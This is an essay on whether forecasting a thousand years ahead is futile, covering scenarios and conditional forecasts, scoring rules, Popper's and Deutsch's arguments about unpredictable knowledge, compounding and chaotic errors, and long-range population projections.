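# Forecasting a thousand years ahead: the arguments that it is futile and the replies

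## What a thousand-year forecast claims

A thousand-year forecast is a claim about the world roughly a millennium from now, made with a stated or implied probability. Philosophers and futurists have made such forecasts, and critics have replied that they are futile because no one can know the far future. Longtermism, roughly the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority today, has made this dispute more important. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both supporters and critics of that view, and one of its four groups of questions concerns how far anyone can predict and control the far future.

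A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it concerns. A thousand-year horizon is enormous by the standards of working forecasters. Some of them count anything ten or more years ahead as long-range, according to the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, though the term has no agreed definition. Demographers look further ahead than most. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), Samir KC explores how the populations of 200 countries and territories could evolve up to 2300. A thousand-year forecast reaches more than three times as far.

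### Forecasts, scenarios and conditions

A description of the year 3026 may be a scenario rather than a forecast. A scenario describes one possible future without claiming that it is the likeliest. Climate scientists rely on this distinction. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible picture of a possible future and adds that "it is not a forecast". In the same glossary, a description of the future becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) also states that scenarios do not ascribe likelihoods.

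Some of the best-known pictures of the year 3000 are scenarios. One of them, in The Kurzweil Library's *Millennium 3000 Scenarios*, has 10 billion people living on Earth and 50 billion in space. A critic who treats those figures as a prediction has misread them. The foreword to The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* disclaims any pretense of coming close to what will occur.

A conditional forecast has the form "if A holds, then B", and the forecaster takes no position on whether A will hold. Climate projections are conditional forecasts. The World Bank explains that they rest on assumptions about future society and technology that may or may not come true.

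Any forecast with a number in it rests on a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence reflects the evidence somebody has at a particular time, so it can change a lot without anyone having made a mistake. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that world population will peak within this century. A decade earlier, the UN's estimate was around 30%. The UN's demographers revised it because fertility in some of the most populous countries had fallen faster than they expected.

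Forecasters usually express doubt about a quantity with an error margin, the range they expect to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. endtropy's *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results* gives two such margins for world population in 2100. The UN's central figure is 10.2 billion people, with a 95% range of 9.0 to 11.4 billion. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecast 8.8 billion, with a 95% range of 6.8 to 11.8 billion. The institute's range is about twice as wide as the UN's, and its central figure lies outside the UN's range. An error margin is only as reliable as the model and assumptions behind it, and these forecasts look less than a century ahead.

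### One statement in three parts

The statement "people live permanently away from Earth in the year 3026" is too vague for anyone to settle whether it came true. It leaves open how many people it would take and whether a space station counts if its crews go home after six months. The meaning of "people" may also be unclear by then. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) considers the possibility that humans transform themselves into one or more new species, in which case somebody would have to decide whether the inhabitants of a Martian town are people.

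Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found that many were worded too vaguely to judge. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is specific enough to judge.

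Here, then, the statement means that on 1 January 3026, at least 1,000 human beings or their recognised descendants live beyond Earth's atmosphere and have lived there continuously for ten years. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but a person in 3026 could check whether they had been met.

The statement involves three questions: what the outcome is (whether people are living out there in 3026), how they came to live there, and when the first permanent settlement began. A forecaster can have a different credence for each. The numbers below are invented only to show the structure.

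| Question | Claim | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| What | In 3026 people live permanently away from Earth | 60% |
| How | They do, and their settlement grew out of a government research base | 20% |
| When | The first permanent settlement began between 2150 and 2200 | 10% |
| All together | All three of these claims are true | 3% |

The 60% covers every route. Besides the 20% for a government base, it might include 15% for private colonists, 15% for habitats built by machines before anyone moves in, and 10% for routes nobody has thought of. A forecaster can be very unsure which of these will happen and still be fairly confident that one of them will. Adding details can lower the probability or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, so a vivid story about the year 3026 cannot be more likely than the outcome it illustrates.

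Forecasting that something will happen by a date is different from forecasting what will be true on that date. A settlement might begin in 2180 and die out in 2600, so the credence that a permanent settlement begins *at some time* before 3026 must be at least as high as the credence that people live in one *in* 3026. The two credences could be 70% and 60%. Bostrom illustrates the same distinction with a traveller. It may be very hard to say where she will be one hour into her journey but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours.

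The probability of an outcome under some condition can also differ from its overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to the conditional forecast "if a technological civilisation still exists in 3026, people live permanently away from Earth". She also gives 80% to such a civilisation existing, and thinks nobody would live away from Earth without one. Her credence in the outcome is then 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Someone else might accept her 75% but give the outcome only 20%, solely because he thinks such a civilisation is less likely to exist.

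### What makes a probability right or wrong

Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance that there will be a town on Mars in 3026. If there is one, a forecaster who said "certainly not" was wrong. But neither outcome alone can refute the 60% forecast, because it allows for both.

Statisticians handle this by scoring forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, this is a single number p, the probability of yes. The Brier score, the oldest rule for such questions, is the penalty (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 60% forecast that people will live off Earth gets a penalty of 0.16 if they do and 0.36 if they don't. For a 90% forecast, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81.

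Under this rule, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by announcing her real credence. If that credence is q and she announces p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q. With a real credence of 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24 if she announces 60% and 0.40 if she announces 100%. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, is also strictly proper, and its penalty is infinite if she gave that outcome zero probability.

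Forecasts of dates can be scored similarly. The forecaster gives a probability distribution over the time until the event, the kind of forecast that *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) covers. One strictly proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier penalties for the forecast probability that the event has happened by each possible date. The rule requires a distribution with a finite average, which a forecaster who puts 30% on "never" does not have. She would have to cut the question off at a fixed date, such as 3026.

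A single score is weak evidence of skill, so Waghmare and Ziegel compare forecasters by their average score over many cases. With many cases one can also check calibration, meaning that about 60% of the events a forecaster called 60% likely happened. Similarly, about 95% of a forecaster's 95% ranges should contain the true value. Economists can run such tests on historical data, and Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that some simple models were reasonably well calibrated at horizons of 10 and 25 years.

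But a forecaster who always announces the average frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster announces 30% every morning, while another announces 80% on a third of mornings and 5% on the rest, and it rains as often as she says. Both are calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score, about 0.085 compared with 0.21. Muehlhauser also cautions that anyone can look good by choosing easy questions, so a score needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the score from a simple extrapolation of the trend.

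Almost none of this machinery can be applied to a thousand-year forecast, because there is only one case and its result comes in long after everyone involved is dead. Anyone who wants to judge the 60% today has to look instead at whether the forecaster's credences fit together, whether her reasons are good, and how her methods have done at horizons short enough to check. Much of the dispute is about whether success at ten years is evidence of anything at a thousand.

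### Hubris and imprudence

Critics accuse people who make such forecasts of hubris, because they claim knowledge that nobody can have. The writer Ziauddin Sardar made a version of this charge at the turn of the millennium, when he wrote that the celebrations had taught, if anything, "our inability to conceive of long periods of time". *And now* (Sardar 2000) includes among the possibilities for the year 3000 a world so different that nobody now can imagine it. If nobody can know what the world will be like then, giving a figure such as 60% is worse than admitting ignorance, because the figure looks like the product of a measurement. Bostrom, who defends long-range thinking, concedes that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable.

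Refusing to forecast can be criticized as imprudent. Governments already make decisions with very long-term consequences, and Bostrom lists nuclear waste, climate and biodiversity as examples. He observes that arguments about these issues often rest on unstated assumptions about humanity's future. Refusing to look ahead leaves those assumptions in place and unexamined.

Both charges could be true at once, and the Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* makes them almost side by side. It argues that humans can no longer avoid responsibility for thinking about the long term, because they now alter the climate and keep weapons that could annihilate the planet, but that having this responsibility does not make them able to meet it.

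### Three different claims of futility

"Forecasting a thousand years ahead is futile" can mean at least three things, and people slide easily from one to the next.

The claim that forecasting a thousand years ahead is futile may mean that precise prediction is impossible. Hardly anyone disputes this if "precise" means saying what will happen, how and when, with near certainty. But it does little to show that such forecasts are useless. An insurer can set sensible premiums without knowing whose house will burn down next year.

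It may mean that no probability is better founded than another, so that 1% for people living off Earth in 3026 is as reasonable as 99%. This is a far stronger claim, and taken literally it is false. Someone who gives 20% to the outcome and 40% to the outcome by way of a government base has made a mistake, whatever happens in 3026. A defender can reply that all *consistent* sets of credences are equally good, which is a serious position. Bostrom, by contrast, treats predictability as a matter of degree. If anyone can rule out even one scenario, or show that one set of credences is less reasonable than another, the future is predictable to that degree. He thinks many aspects of humanity's future pass this test. It is much harder to say whether claims about society in 3026 pass it, and most of the real disagreement is about that question.

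Calling forecasting futile may also mean that it is not worth the effort, which depends on how much work a forecast takes and whether it would help anyone make a decision. A forecast can be well founded and still useless. For example, the Sun will almost certainly be shining in 3026, but nobody needs to act on that. A shaky forecast may be worth having when a decision has large consequences. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that each of these implicitly relies on prediction, since lessons from the past help only if they will still apply. That seems right, but it shows only that planners need some foresight, not that they need to forecast a thousand years ahead.

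There are four main arguments that such forecasts are futile. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only later. The second argument is that errors compound. Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* raises the possibility that human societies are chaotic, so that differences too small to measure now produce very large differences later. The third is that past forecasters, including experts, often did badly at predicting events a few years or decades ahead. Finally, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superintelligence, a mind far beyond humans in nearly every intellectual field, will become the main driver of events, and that human forecasters cannot predict what will happen after it arrives.

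## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history. His target was historicism, the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws, patterns or trends behind it. Marx was his main example, and Popper thought such prophecies politically dangerous as well as mistaken. His argument has five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through one by one:

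1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicists have set themselves an impossible aim.

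McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the move from the first two steps to the third. Malthus predicted mass starvation because resources were limited and the population was growing. He couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population, and his forecast failed.

A forecast also adds to what people know, and they can act on it in ways that make it false. Marx predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism, but capitalists could read his books and, as McDonough points out, change their practices to avoid a revolution. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the events it concerns.

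Few people dispute the first step, and it is very hard to deny over a thousand years. Someone in 1026 would have needed to know about vaccines and electricity to describe today's world. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step.

### Why nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that he conceded this falls short of a logical proof. He published a longer proof in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

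If a machine that predicts by calculation tries to predict its own state an hour from now, it can't finish before the hour is up. It has to describe its present state and then everything it will do during the hour, including the work of making the prediction. Popper extended this argument from single predictors to groups of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

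An outsider would not face quite the same obstacle, since a large computer can predict what a pocket calculator will display. But to predict a scientist's next discovery reliably, an outsider would need to know most of what the scientist knows and reach the answer first, which would make the discovery the outsider's. Humanity as a whole has no outsider who could predict its discoveries.

Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, explains the second step with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre concludes that nobody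 can predict a radically new concept, because predicting it would mean producing it.

The example works because the forecaster has to say what the invention is. If he had predicted only that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, he could have been right without inventing anything.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, developed a later version of the argument. He calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. A good explanation, in his sense, is one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts.

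In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch considers someone in 1900 who tries to forecast energy production. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. If somebody had magically told the forecaster about it, Deutsch adds, the forecaster might have concluded that people would burn far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. This forecast would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear power.

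Deutsch counts moral and political ideas, as well as science, among the knowledge that upsets forecasts. This closes a gap that McDonough found in Popper's wording. Popper's first step is about human knowledge in general, but his second covers only scientific knowledge. McDonough thinks the argument therefore does not rule out forecasts by someone like Oswald Spengler, who claimed in *The Decline of the West* to grasp the destiny of whole cultures intuitively. McDonough does not try to prove that anyone has such a grasp, and Spengler's intuitions are of little use to a forecaster unless someone can check them.

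Deutsch also says that nobody can know in advance which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. Even a forecast of the orbit of Mars assumes that nobody will have moved the planet, which people might want to do in a hundred, a thousand or a million years. He still regards the forecast as reasonable, because moving Mars would take an extreme change in the human condition. Forecasts about a society that keeps creating knowledge can fail without such an extreme change. People in a static society can predict their great-great-grandchildren's lives for as long as the society lasts, but Deutsch says that people in a dynamic society cannot foresee the future even if their society survives.

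Deutsch applies this argument to probabilities too. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, within a hundred years. Deutsch rejects such figures. But he accepts that astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit Earth in the next thousand years, because that figure comes from a good explanation. He does not accept a similar figure for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant region of comets, or from elsewhere in the galaxy.

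Thousand-year forecasts are nearly always probabilities, so this extension matters. But it is harder to defend than the rest of his argument, because MacIntyre's contradiction does not arise when a forecaster gives only a probability. A drug company cannot know how its trials will turn out, but it can estimate from experience what share of its drugs will pass. Deutsch could answer that the estimate holds only while drug research stays much the same. That is a good reason to distrust the company's estimate over a thousand years, but it does not make the estimate incoherent.

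### What the second step leaves open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things people will know later but do not know now. It follows that nobody knows them now, but it does not follow that there will be many of them. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is correct, but he has not shown that the exam contains any such questions.

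The article still argues that unforeseen discoveries will probably influence history, since they have done so in the past. Over a thousand years, this is almost certain. But the argument then rests on experience instead of logic, and experience can also support some claims about how knowledge will grow.

One such claim is that somebody will solve a particular problem. The article notes that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. A physicist today can likewise expect that someone will unify quantum mechanics and general relativity, even if the physicist cannot write down any part of the theory. Such forecasts may be wrong, but they are not contradictory.

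Deutsch's own work shows how easily a forecast of this kind turns into prophecy. Walker asked him about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* on humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had said people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, he had made a mistake. He defended only the weaker claim that no known law limits the human lifespan and that people could undo the damage of ageing if they knew how. This gives some reason to think that a cure for ageing is possible, but not that it will arrive by a particular date.

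Forecasters can also predict how fast a field will move. For decades, engineers could use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, to forecast that number without knowing which inventions would keep the doubling going. But the rule cannot hold for a thousand years. Five hundred doublings would multiply the number by about 10¹⁵⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

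Some facts will remain true whatever people discover. No mathematician will ever find the largest prime number, because Euclid proved that there isn't one. Physical limits may similarly constrain the far future if present physics is right about them.

Even Popper's proof about predictors does not rule out forecasts like these. A computer cannot have the full result of a calculation in advance, but it can establish something about that result. Before working out which name comes first in a list, for example, it can establish that its sorting program will finish and will put the names in alphabetical order.

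### Popper's own restriction

Straight after the five steps, Popper wrote that they rule out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Other social predictions remain possible, so economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

He thought that most predictions in the natural sciences have this conditional form too. Astronomers can predict an eclipse outright, but only because the solar system is isolated from other systems and repeats the same motions. He said that such long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and that modern society is surely not one of them.

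Making a forecast conditional does not by itself escape the argument. The claim that people will live permanently away from Earth in 3026 if a technological civilisation still exists is conditional, but its truth depends on what that civilisation has learned about living in space. Popper's exemption covers conditional predictions that follow from a testable theory. *Can we predict the future course of history?* suggests that the exemption may cover cliodynamics, in which Peter Turchin and others build mathematical models of social change and test them on historical data. Turchin distinguishes this kind of prediction from prophecy.

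### Masrani and Daniel

In 2020, Vaden Masrani used Popper's argument to criticize longtermism in his essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*. Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in comments on the EA Forum that astronomers and climate scientists already make some long-run predictions, so the question is whether longtermists need a kind that nobody can make. If Popper allows predictions that hold under certain conditions, those may be enough for longtermists.

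Daniel also asked what Popper's argument would imply about climate policy. The harm warming does by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture and how people adapt, which all depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Daniel did not think it followed that governments should do nothing. He thought that forecasting the climate and forecasting advanced AI differ only in degree, since forecasters extend current trends in both cases. If Moore's law continued, for example, they could work out when a given sum of money would buy as much computing power as a human brain.

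Masrani answered in 2021 that the difference is one of kind, because climate scientists can use laws while forecasters of AI have only trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can use the law of gravity to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, or that two moons of Uranus will collide in a million years. Climate scientists can likewise use the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour. But trends stop, so a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

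Masrani finds the same mistake in longtermist estimates of how many people will ever live. He reproduces six scenarios in which the forecasters multiply a number of centuries by a number of lives per century, with totals from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵. He thinks every scenario makes the mistake, so offering six does not correct it.

Masrani is right that trends are not laws, and Popper made the same distinction. But a temperature forecast for 2100 combines the two, because it relies both on the greenhouse effect, which links emissions to warming, and on assumptions about future society and technology. Masrani accepts that only the simplest climate predictions have strong support. He cites a 2008 survey in which 19% of climate scientists thought computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

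Daniel's comparison shows only that people can plan sensibly around unpredictable discoveries for about eighty years, but over a thousand years such discoveries have more than twelve times as long to accumulate.

The two men disagree less than Masrani's opening claim suggests. He begins by saying that Popper proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity, but later accepts that some forecasts are more reasonable than others and that forecasters may extend a trend for a while. He objects to extending it arbitrarily far, which leaves open how far a trend can reasonably be extended.

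The blog post *Revisiting Popper* (2009) reaches Popper's conclusion without his logical proof. It argues that history is too varied and too dependent on chance for any general theory to predict large changes. It compares history to a young planetary system full of debris, where physicists know the forces at work but cannot predict the outcome. A reader replied that physicists can reliably predict such systems by simulation. That may be true of planets, because the laws to simulate are known, but nobody has comparable laws for societies.

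### Does Popper overshoot?

In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2021) argued that Popper's critique overshoots its goal. He distinguished forms of prediction that appear possible from those that do not. He also discussed how researchers could study macrohistory, the large-scale patterns of the past, and the long-range future in a way that meets Popper's own test of a scientific theory, falsifiability.

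Nobody alive today will see whether a claim about the year 3026 comes true, but the theory behind it can still be falsifiable. A theory about why empires collapse, for example, has implications for past empires, and new evidence about those could refute it. A theory that passes such tests might still fail in the future, particularly if people learn something that nobody in past empires knew.

In an earlier Oxford seminar, *Physical eschatology* (2020), Sandberg explained that astronomers are less reluctant than most scientists to make long-term predictions because they have strong theories and study relatively simple systems with little noise. Popper set similar conditions for predicting eclipses. But systems vary in how simple they are and how often outside events disturb them, which suggests that there is no sharp line between predicting eclipses and predicting revolutions. A forecaster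 can ask how closely a particular question meets these conditions, and the answer may differ between two questions about the same society.

### How much of a thousand-year forecast is left

Popper's argument also applies to the earlier forecast that people will live permanently away from Earth in 3026. It most weakens the prediction of how this will happen. The invented forecaster gave only a 10% probability to routes that nobody has thought of, which looks far too low with a thousand years of discoveries to come. The argument weakens the prediction of when almost as much, because the date depends on the pace of discovery, which can only be estimated from a trend.

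How much this argument weakens a forecast of what will happen depends on how easily new knowledge could change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 60% chance if no unforeseen discovery or idea overturns her reasoning, and knows nothing about what happens otherwise. If there is a 10% chance in each century that her reasoning is overturned, it has only about a 35% chance of lasting all ten centuries (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

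Her credence that people will live away from Earth could then be anywhere from 21%, if an upset always prevents it, to 86%, if an upset always leads to it. If the chance of an upset is only 1% per century, the range is 54% to 64%. These numbers are invented, but they give a definite meaning to Popper's phrase about the extent of knowledge's influence.

Deutsch would probably call the 10% figure itself a prophecy, since it is a claim about how knowledge will grow. Past upsets help somewhat in estimating it, but nobody can measure it well, so the width of the range is uncertain too.

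Forecasters may still know something about what follows when an unforeseen discovery upsets a forecast. The discoveries that Malthus failed to foresee mostly moved events in the direction hungry people wanted, because people look for knowledge that solves their problems. That tendency would help a forecaster who knew what people in 3026 will want, but wants change too. In Deutsch's energy example, scientists discovered a new source of power, and then many people decided they did not want it.

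## How forecast errors grow over a thousand years

Over 1,000 years, growth of 1% a year multiplies a quantity by about 21,000, while growth of 2% a year multiplies it by about 400 million. A forecaster who expects 1% when the true rate is 2% is wrong by about 10% after ten years and by a factor of about 19,000 after 1,000 years.

Compounding makes a large difference well within a thousand years. Newell, Pizer and Prest, economists who study how to value climate damage, point out that income per person in 2200 could be $150,000 or $5 million, depending on whether it grows at 1% or 3% a year. They consider that range of growth rates consistent with recent studies of historical data.

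Population growth, like Moore's law, cannot continue indefinitely. In the early 2000s, UN demographers calculated how large the world's population would become if fertility stayed at its level at the time. According to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ*, there would be 244 billion people in 2150 and 134 trillion in 2300, or nearly one person for every square metre of land.

### Three ways for errors to grow

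Because growth compounds, it helps to express an error margin as a factor. "A factor of two either way" means a range from half the central forecast to double it. The formulas below apply to the natural logarithm of a quantity, where an error of x corresponds to a factor of eˣ in the quantity.

In a random walk, every year brings a surprise whose effect never fades. An economy behaves like this if it never recovers the output it loses in a bad year. If the surprises are independent with standard deviation σ, the forecast error after t years has standard deviation σ√t. This grows more slowly than t because good and bad surprises partly cancel.

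If the trend is uncertain, the forecaster does not know the average growth rate. If her uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of τ, the forecast error after t years has a standard deviation of τt. The yearly errors do not cancel, because she makes the same mistake every year.

In a mean-reverting process, the effect of each shock fades over time. If a fraction ρ of any departure from the average survives each year, and each year's shock has standard deviation σ, then the error of a forecast t years ahead has standard deviation σ√((1 − ρ²ᵗ)/(1 − ρ²)). This rises at first and then levels off at σ/√(1 − ρ²). The rate of fading is easier to picture as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a departure to disappear.

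The table gives 95% ranges for invented examples of a random walk, a mean-reverting process and a trend with an uncertain growth rate. In the first two, the yearly surprises have a standard deviation of 2%, and deviations in the mean-reverting process have a half-life of 20 years. In the third, the forecaster's uncertainty about the growth rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

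| Process | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | factor of 1.13 either way | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Uncertain trend | 1.10 | 2.7 | 18,000 |
| Mean-reverting | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The three processes look almost the same at ten years. A forecaster whose ten-year forecasts are usually within about 10% could be forecasting any of them, and her margin of error at a thousand years could be 16% or a factor of 18,000. This is one reason why accuracy at ten years is weak evidence of accuracy at a thousand, unless the forecaster also knows what kind of process she is forecasting.

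Longer records improve her estimate of a trend only slowly, because she needs four times as many years of data to halve the standard error. If growth has a fixed average and yearly surprises with a standard deviation of 2%, then 118 years of data give that average with a standard error of 0.02/√118, or about 0.18 percentage points. With future surprises included, the 95% range at 1,000 years runs from about 1/45 of the central forecast to about 45 times it.

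Growth may not have a fixed average. If the growth rate follows a random walk, errors in the logarithm of the forecast quantity eventually grow in proportion to the forecast horizon raised to the power of 1.5, so a horizon ten times as long makes the error about 32 times as large.

Real quantities mix these processes. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, modelled income per person in 113 countries using records from 1900 to 2017. They split each country's income into a part that all countries share and the country's own departure from it. These departures revert slowly to an average. The 90% range for their half-life, pooled across all the countries, is 78 to 502 years, and the figure for the United States is about 400 years.

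With a half-life of 400 years, less than a fifth of a country's present lead or lag would be left after a thousand. By then, the margin of error around its *relative* income would have nearly stopped growing. The margin around the world's income would keep widening, because the global part has no fixed level to return to. It might therefore be easier to forecast how unequal countries will be in 3026 than how rich they will be, provided that countries still exist and the model still applies.

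### Chaos and the limits of measurement

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially even if the forecaster knows the laws perfectly. The standard formula is

error(t) = error(0) · e^(λt)

where error(0) is the error in measuring the system today and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast errors grow. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of at most E, her forecast is useful until t = ln(E/error(0))/λ.

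Better measurement extends a forecast only a little, because how far ahead the forecast can reach grows with the logarithm of the measurements' accuracy. Suppose errors in some weather system double every two days. Instruments that are twice as accurate extend the forecast by two days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate extend it by only about twenty.

The solar system is chaotic too, but on a much longer timescale. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar showed that errors in calculating the orbits of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. In one of his examples, an error of 15 metres in Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. That is Earth's distance from the Sun, so the calculation can no longer predict where on its orbit Earth will be. Measuring today's position to within 1.5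 centimetres, a thousand times better, would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

Chaos is no obstacle to forecasting the planets' positions a thousand years ahead. By Laskar's rule, it would add less than half a centimetre to an initial error of 15 metres over that time. A slightly wrong figure for the length of Earth's orbit would affect the forecast more, because the resulting error in position grows in proportion to time, but astronomers can still calculate the planets' positions in 3026 very accurately.

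Billiard balls become unpredictable within seconds. The physicist Michael Berry calculated how quickly this happens, and Nassim Taleb popularized the calculation in *The Black Swan* (2007). Because the balls are round, a small error in where one ball strikes another becomes a larger error in the direction they leave, and the error keeps growing as they roll. In Taleb's account, anyone predicting the ninth collision has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and anyone predicting the fifty-sixth has to include an electron at the edge of the universe.

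If each collision in a game of billiards multiplies the forecast error by 30, nine collisions multiply it by about 20 trillion, and 56 multiply it by about 10⁸³. The number of years a forecast covers therefore matters less than how many times the error multiplies in that period. A thousand years is a very short time for forecasting the motion of the planets, but far too long for forecasting a game of billiards.

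Nobody has measured how fast errors multiply in human history. Kopczynski and Koren, in *One Thousand Years*, a speech for a secular winter solstice, suggest that they grow as they would in a gearbox running backwards. They describe an exhibit in San Francisco in which a motor turns the first gear 200 times a minute and each stage slows the motion by a factor of 60, so that the last gear will take 13.7 billion years to turn once. The machine is easy to predict when the motor drives it. But if somebody could turn the last gear and tried to predict how far the first would spin, an error of a tenth of an arcsecond in the last gear's position would make the prediction wrong by roughly 100 billion turns.

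Kopczynski and Koren conclude that even the best technologist, historian and sociologist combined could not forecast a thousand years ahead. They also object to inventing scenarios, because a vivid example may make people forget how little they know. The gearbox example shows what would follow if history multiplied errors at such a rate, but it is not evidence that history does. Kopczynski and Koren make some very broad forecasts themselves, such as that humanity will be dead or have far more power to alter the universe, or both.

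### Why averages can survive chaos

A Galton board is an upright board with rows of pins. A ball dropped from the top bounces left or right at each pin, and a tiny difference in how it starts can change where it lands, so nobody can predict the path of one ball for long. But after thousands of balls, the piles at the bottom form nearly the same bell shape every time.

Averages are predictable when they combine many roughly independent events and no single event counts for much. The typical error in an average of n such events shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will fall between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time, although each toss is unpredictable.

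Errors in forecasting a chaotic system grow quickly, but they stop growing once they are as large as the range of values the system can take. A forecaster who cannot calculate the weather in Oslo on 1 July next year can use the historical range for that date. If the climate stayed the same, her margin of error for 1 July 3026 would be no wider.

Some features of a human population can be predicted much further ahead than others. A delay of a few minutes can change which child a couple conceives, so a trivial disturbance today could eventually lead to a different set of people being alive. No one can predict who will be alive in 3026, but a demographer can still expect about half the babies born that year to be girls, unless sex selection has changed the ratio.

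Averaging over many people reduces forecast errors less when one event affects everybody at once. A single leader's decision to use nuclear weapons could change the world's average lifespan, and an invention can begin with one person and spread to billions. A forecaster who relies on the size of a population therefore also has to check whether people's choices are independent enough for their differences to cancel.

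### World population in 2300

The most ambitious statistical projections of human quantities, such as population, stop at 2300, more than 700 years short of 3026. The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) has a main scenario in which world population peaks at 9.22 billion in 2075, dips, and then slowly rises to 8.97 billion in 2300. In this scenario, every country's fertility eventually settles at replacement level, the number of children per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run.

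Small changes to that assumption have large effects. If women have 0.3 more children on average than replacement requires, the population in 2300 is four times as large, at 36.4 billion. With 0.2 fewer, it is a quarter as large, at 2.3 billion. The demographers describe projections over one to three centuries as "little more than guesses" and present theirs to show where current trends would lead.

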